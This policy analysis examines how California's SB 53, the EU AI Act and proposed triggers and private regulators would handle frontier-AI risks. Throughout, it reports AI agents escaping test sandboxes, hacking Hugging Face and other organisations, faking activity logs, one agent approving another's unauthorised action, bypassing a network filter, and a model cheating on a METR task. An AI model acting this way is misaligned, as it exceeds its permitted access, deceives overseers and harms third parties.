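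California's legislators had partly foreseen the problem. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

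The difficulty is the definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the Hugging Face breach arguably fits none of the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) each count only if they lead to death or injury. The third requires a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

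The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exclusion for evaluations does not cover ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, because it was designed to test hacking and not to make models deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law does exclude this kind of evaluation.

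In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local has since reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that there was deception. The remaining condition is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to meet because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. An attorney general could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and that both had just happened. A court might accept that argument, but if a court has to decide whether the reporting duty applies, no report will be filed within 15 days.

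The state would have learned little even from a report. The form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

These limits came out of the bargaining over the bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took assessments of internal models out of public view. An earlier committee analysis shows that the bill once also required annual third-party audits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so his claim can't be tested, and Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill.

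The European chapter does better on paper, because providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the research exemption makes it doubtful that the duty to report incidents would cover a model its maker never meant to sell. The Commission also had no power to investigate until two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

So the public learned about the incident mostly because two companies chose to talk about it. OpenAI also commissioned an outside review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the company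 missed several warnings in those months that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the proposed wording, which covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but, read literally, not the eight weeks before it, which a regulator would have most wanted to hear about, because the agents were then mostly exploiting OpenAI's own systems. Arnold and Llerena propose a wider test, under which developers would report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, including safety failures that have not yet hurt anyone. They would limit the burden through confidentiality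 and longer deadlines for less urgent events.

### Abilities added after the test

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it before sale and again after a "substantial modification". This suits a medical scanner whose software changes twice a year. With a general model, much of the change happens outside the model. For example, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the harness (the software around the model), not the model.

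Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call improvements of this kind "non-model gains". They divide the main ones into three kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from letting a model use more computing power when it answers. With one such technique, a small model from the Qwen family performed on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
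- **Systems gain** comes from the tools and software that people build around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data or a government's knowledge of nuclear physics.

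Most frontier rules rely on the developer to find a model's dangerous abilities before release and guard against them. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, which makes them easy to regulate. But extra computing time and software cost much less, and anyone can copy a good software design once it is known. According to this argument, a developer therefore cannot test every system that others will later build on its model, and the tests will miss more as models become better at using tools.

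Thresholds based on training have the same weakness. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This partly answers Ball's complaint that older thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to that later training. But a company that builds an agent around someone else's model does no training, so it adds nothing to the count however capable the agent becomes. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations may also match one trained with just over that number if it has longer to work on a problem.

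SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

Goemans and colleagues ran no new experiments, and they concede that it is hard to say how large asset gains are. One objection with some force is that the model may still be the best place to intervene, because many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap improvements increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the most dangerous things still require the best models. That seems right, and they want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved to the businesses that build on its models.

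The July incident is a case their scheme hardly provides for, because no outside company built the system. OpenAI wrote that the message board let agents in separate test runs pool their work and computing power, and so achieve far more than any single agent could have. The agents had in effect assembled a larger system out of their own test environment, which testing each agent on its own would also have missed.

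The EU's Code of Practice does the most to address later changes, because it requires monitoring after a model reaches the market. For the remaining gaps, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assess what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model can do. They would also extend some of model developers' current duties to the makers of unusually capable systems, such as coding agents that far outperform the model inside them. Neither SB 53 nor the systemic-risk chapter clearly imposes such duties on these makers. A model that kept learning after release would be even harder to govern under these rules, for the reason Glenn gave about annual audits.

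### Acts that no person carries out

Criminal law is mostly about what people do and intend. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, people would call it cyber-espionage, and that it would probably be a crime under that law and eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. But according to published accounts, no person meant to break into Hugging Face, and an AI model cannot be a defendant. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

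The AI Act instead requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop them. This works when a system makes a recommendation and then waits, but less well when an agent takes thousands of steps in a few hours. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack.

OpenAI's account also describes one agent approving another's action with no human involved. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a deadline of six minutes. An inspector who checked only for a pause before each risky action would have missed that the approval came from another agent.

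SB 53 addresses harm by autonomous AI more directly than most laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The definition therefore does not require a human culprit. However, it covers only harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which would exclude an unsupervised agent that robbed one small business, and it triggers only planning and reporting duties.

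Goemans and colleagues propose measures for agents, including limits on what an agent can access, a unique identifier so that investigators can trace its actions to someone, and tests of how agents behave in groups. SB 53 does not explicitly require any of these. The identifiers would help most with agents that customers run in public, and less in a case like OpenAI's, where the agents used stolen credentials.

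### Risks that no sector regulator sees whole

When AI is part of a medical device or a lift, the authority that already regulates the product can supervise the AI too, and the AI Act builds on this arrangement. But the same general agent may read a patient's letters, move money between accounts and rewrite a company's software. The health, banking and cybersecurity authorities would each see only one part of its work, and some dangers would not be visible in any single part. Goemans and colleagues mention "monoculture", in which many organisations depend on one model and share its hidden flaws, and cascades, in which agents in linked financial markets trigger one another's mistakes.

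The EU addresses this partly through the AI Office within the Commission, which oversees general-purpose models directly, whatever sector they are used in. Several bodies still share enforcement of the AI Act as a whole, but one authority can now see the model itself, though not everything people do with it.

California gave the job to its Office of Emergency Services, which runs a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal use. SB 53 allows the office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It has no similar provision for the summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with "a specific need to know". Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions confusing, because the summaries are among the most likely places for early evidence of a national security threat to appear, and a state office can do little about such a threat.

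SB 53 largely leaves out the federal government's own use of AI. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Governments also hold the classified data that might produce the largest asset gains. A state has constitutional reasons to leave federal activity alone, but as a result nobody has to report to California on what may be some of the most capable combinations of models and data.

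### What the newer rules can compel

The new instruments differ most in who can enforce them and how much a violation costs.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk chapter | Presumption above 10^25 training operations, or designation | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | European Commission, through the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
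| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; main duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents and internal-use assessments | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | For reports, a critical safety incident as California defines it | Publish safety protocols; report incidents | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
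| California SB 813 | An auditor applies for official designation | Auditors meet standards of skill and independence; developers have no duty | Government Operations Agency | Loss of the designation |
| White House accord | A company signs | Internal controls and outside auditing | None with legal force | None in law |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the EU's enforcement powers, which include access to the models themselves. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. The European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall does not help with a model that was never released. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model, and it lacks SB 1047's proposed requirement that developers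 keep a working way to shut their models down.

Regulators need enough staff to use their legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In California, lawmakers said it was "unclear" whether AI companies were obeying state law at all, according to Mission Local.

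New York's law is tougher than California's in some respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have applied in July. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident in identical words. This lets companies follow one definition in all three states, but it also means that the gap the Hugging Face breach exposed in California's law exists in the other two.

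On 4 September three state lawmakers, including Wiener, asked the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). A voluntary accord followed on 29 September, but it came from the White House. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies keep to the accord, outside auditors might see internal models that no state law gives them access to, but no court can enforce it. Companies can also drop their own safety frameworks when competition becomes too strong.

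Congress had passed nothing comparable. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled, even though Newsom and major AI companies were asking for national standards. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the Trump administration had been trying to stop states from acting alone. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expected a chance to pass federal legislation early in 2027, when a new Congress arrives, and wanted a law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing.

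Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. No part of the act applies where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal law that preempted SB 53 could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

### Private regulators as a rival remedy

Ball doubts that any government agency can keep up with frontier AI, because companies update their models almost weekly and a rule about a particular model soon describes something that no longer exists. He would regulate the company instead, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. He also treats the transition to advanced AI as a separate problem, which may need a different regulatory regime from the period afterward.

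Under Ball's proposal, the government would license and supervise several private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that did would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball argues for having several because nobody yet knows which method works, and competition is a way to find out.

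California came close to trying this. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of SB 813 would have required the Attorney General to designate private regulators for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued over harm from a model that one of these regulators had certified, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Fathom sponsored the bill. Ball held a fellowship there when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his own.

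The legislature removed most of this. The final text (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a landmark (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but the law no longer includes the reward that was supposed to make companies volunteer. It may still be useful, because auditors with official standards and some experience would make it easier to introduce compulsory audits later. Virginia's legislature is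 moving more slowly and has ordered a study of the idea (PRIA).

Developers may choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against this, and SB 813 bars auditors from accepting payment that depends on their findings, but auditors may still hope for repeat business. Goemans and colleagues add that supervision of whole companies can turn into box-ticking, that licensing can favour established firms, and that neither covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

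The incentive also doesn't suit the July incident. Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse has little value when no customer was involved and the danger came from the developer's own laboratory. The supervision Ball describes would suit the incident much better, because a certifier examining OpenAI's research practices might have asked why test agents could write to a shared store.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would keep the private evaluators but make their testing compulsory. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes his June 2026 essay, which compares AI models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Qualified third parties would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Blocking a release would not have prevented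 an attack that began inside a laboratory. Anthropic's accompanying framework comes closer to addressing that problem because it would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and to unredacted risk reports, and leave them largely free to publish their findings.

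## How an institution would know that the transition has begun

Many plans for governing the transition are staged, with light duties now and heavier ones once AI reaches a certain point. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) treats regulation as a game in which either the regulator or the company moves first, and suggests choosing who moves first according to how capable AI systems are. A staged plan needs a trigger that specifies what to measure, who measures it, what level counts, and what duty follows.

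The arrival of AGI would make a poor trigger even if everyone agreed on a definition, because people may recognise it only in hindsight. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date AGI to "about this time". Institutions need something they can measure sooner, and the main candidates are training compute, capability tests, the share of AI research done by AI, and serious incidents.

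### Training compute

The EU's presumption of systemic risk and California's SB 53 both rely on training compute. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so a legal duty can begin before the model exists. A model might also perform below its ability on a test, but that wouldn't change its training compute.

Outsiders seldom know how much computation was used to train a model, because leading developers rarely publish the figure. One outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos model at about 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold, but this is a guess based on the company's total supply of computing power.

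The known fault of compute as a signal is that AI ability can start growing faster when compute does not. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator who watched only compute would have missed the change. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers must have their models tested than for showing that the transition has begun.

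### Capability tests

The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how long a task would take a person. Agents usually finish faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The paper also cautions that an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,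 and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

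One reason was a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more. As models approach the top of the range, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so a legal threshold would also need a rule for counting them.

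METR published new measurements on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks than the old set, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

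In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons of this kind are badly misleading. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, he says, while real research is messy. He cites OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Models also look less impressive on other tests. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12%.

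Naam's objection is strong for rules about replacing workers, who have to be reliable in messy conditions. It is weaker for rules about hacking, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Each threshold therefore has to fit the danger it covers.

Who runs the tests also matters. METR is independent of the developers but needs their cooperation to test models before release. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

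### How early the trigger would have to be

An institution needs time to act, and models improve in the meantime. Suppose it wants to be ready before AI systems can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If H is that target, L the time the institution needs and D the doubling time, the trigger has to be at

H / 2^(L/D).

If horizons double every four months and an institution needs 24 months to act, horizons grow 2^6 = 64-fold in that time, so the trigger must be near 167/64, or 2.6 hours. If they double every seven months, they grow about 10.8-fold, and the trigger can be as high as 15.5 hours.

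| Time needed to act | Trigger if horizons double every 4 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 2.6 hours | 15.5 hours |

These figures assume that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, which is not guaranteed. A model with a month-long horizon also might not be able to do a month of someone's job, because METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR compares the result to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do.

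Even so, the calculation shows how soon an institution would have to move. METR gives GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, a horizon of about 2.3 hours under the original method, just below the 2.6-hour trigger. On the larger set of tasks in January 2026, it scored about 3.6 hours, which would still be above the trigger after a 20% cut. Whether GPT-5 would have set off the trigger therefore depends on the edition of the test. Either way, an institution that needed 24 months should have started work in about the second half of 2025. Under the slower doubling time, it could wait until the horizon reached 15.5 hours, but that is almost exactly where METR's old measurements stopped being reliable.

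### The share of AI research that AI does

If AI speeds up AI research, doubling times may shorten, and a trigger based on past doubling times would then come too late. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one speaker at the 2025 Capitol forum defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation".

Anthropic publishes a direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led." In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

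METR studied how much faster research was going at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

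The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If a law set the threshold at a doubling of the growth rate, people could dispute almost any of these analytical choices.

Simpler measures can be even more misleading. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, six times METR's estimate for the pace of progress. Counting code has a similar problem, because a company could write far more code without a matching gain in research. One reader gave an example in a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs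 both in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made checking harder. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from a regulator with secure facilities.

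### Serious incidents

Incidents show what systems do outside a benchmark and are hard to dismiss as speculation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. OpenAI made an announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, as did Google on 18 September.

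An institution that uses incidents as its trigger acts only after harm has occurred. It may also learn of them late. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies the previous May, but Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. It can also be unclear whose system was responsible. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

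An incident may also reveal more about a company's precautions than about its model. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model internet access during a test. If that access had been blocked, the model would have been just as capable but caused no incident, so a year without incidents would be weak evidence that the transition had not begun.

### If-then commitments

In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Holden Karnofsky described a general form for triggers, the if-then commitment. A developer promises that *if* a model has a certain capability, *then* certain protections must be in place, and that it will delay release or development until they are. Regulators could also impose such commitments.

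In Karnofsky's main example, the capability, or "tripwire", is that a model could advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests more than 10% as a substantial chance, and imagines a person with perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

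People can agree on the commitment without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong protections soon, while someone who expects it in 50 years will expect little more than some testing. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other capabilities could serve as tripwires.

The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a weapon, so nobody can run it. Most developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, though it may still succeed with better prompts, more training or more tools. If a model passes, the result is ambiguous. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

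A developer may recognise a threshold only after passing it. Karnofsky's answer is a buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest that the capability is fairly near. A buffer helps, but someone has to decide how near is near enough, and that decision may delay a company's valuable product. Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to be useful for learning what works, but not to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

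### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first if-then policies, originally committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested roughly this kind of "escape clause" for when a developer outside the commitments was close to building something more capable. He hoped such a case was not imminent, but close competition is normal among leading AI companies.

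The policy still has thresholds. One concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic's handling of it in 2026 is the best documented test of the objection about late recognition. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company then changed the threshold.

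In that report Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and that METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had crossed it.

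Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, the company had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, and a buffer is supposed to let a company act on a forecast.

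If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, however, the company recognised the crossing almost four months late. With a doubling time of four months, that delay is about one doubling, so an institution that needed 24 months to act would have to set its trigger at 1.3 hours instead of 2.6.

It is also unclear what the threshold required Anthropic to do. Later in the autumn, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and described it as a proactive step towards a higher standard. He did not present it as a requirement of the threshold.

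Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in and letting it publish conclusions that contradicted the August report. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, changed it, decided when it had been met, and chose what the public could read. It controls its other safety goals in much the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set a goal for finding ways around its safeguards, judged in October that it had met the goal early, and took it off the list 13 days later. The company keeps the old wording online, so readers can at least compare the original goal with the result.

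### OpenAI's levels and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by their dangerous abilities. As Karnofsky described the version in force in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and had to stop developing it if the risk reached "critical", the level above "high".

This kind of trigger had some effect in August 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, as Karnofsky recommends.

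On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later but reserved the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group. This does not necessarily contradict its older rule, under which the Critical level meant stopping development, because that rule concerned the risk that remained after safeguards. But by 17 November, when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported the next launch, OpenAI was selling two more Critical-rated models as ordinary products.

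Most of the other halts that year followed trouble that had already happened:

- After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
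- OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter on 20 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the announcement.
- On 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

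These pauses show that a leading developer can bear the consequences of stopping. OpenAI paused several times within two months, probably faster than a public authority could have. But each company decided how much to stop and when it was safe to resume, and no outsider had the power to overrule it. After the September filter incident, OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own confidence in additional safeguards.

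Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block either step. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Warning signs and low-regret measures

In its 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists listed signs for US officials to watch: automated research, long autonomous work, and AI that contributes meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. The first two have at least rough public measures, but the third has no comparable one, and the best evidence about it is probably classified. Some forum participants also suggested watching for increased bioweapons activity, which could reveal that AI was helping people who previously lacked the skill.

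The list is not yet a trigger because it sets no numerical threshold for any of the three signs and doesn't require officials to act, even if all three appear. The lack of thresholds does make the list less likely to become obsolete when a test does.

The report relies more on "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whether or not AGI comes soon. The government would build its own capacity to test models, and agencies would rehearse their response to misuse, loss of control and rapid spread. Companies would have a secure channel for reporting worrying behaviour without fear of an unclear or punitive response. A central office, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would combine intelligence and plans from different agencies.

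These measures do not depend on recognising the right moment, and they could also shorten the time needed to act. If preparation cut that time from 24 months to 12, the trigger would move from 2.6 hours to 21, assuming a four-month doubling time. However, a background paper in the same report warns that oversight needs detailed technical knowledge inside government, which hires slowly. The central office would also have no control over AI development, so even if its warning were correct, someone else with the authority would have to act on it.

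## A United Nations convention, observatory or agency for AGI

The United Nations is the obvious candidate for such authority over dangers that cross borders. The Millennium Project has published the fullest study of how a UN body for AGI might work. Its head, Jerome Glenn, then chaired a panel whose 2025 report asked the General Assembly to consider an observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a feasibility study for an agency. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The General Assembly has so far created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, and neither has power over developers.

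### The Millennium Project's study

In the first of the study's three phases, the Millennium Project collected answers to 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, and how people could control and govern it. The answers came from 55 experts and leaders in the field in the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for this phase, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026).

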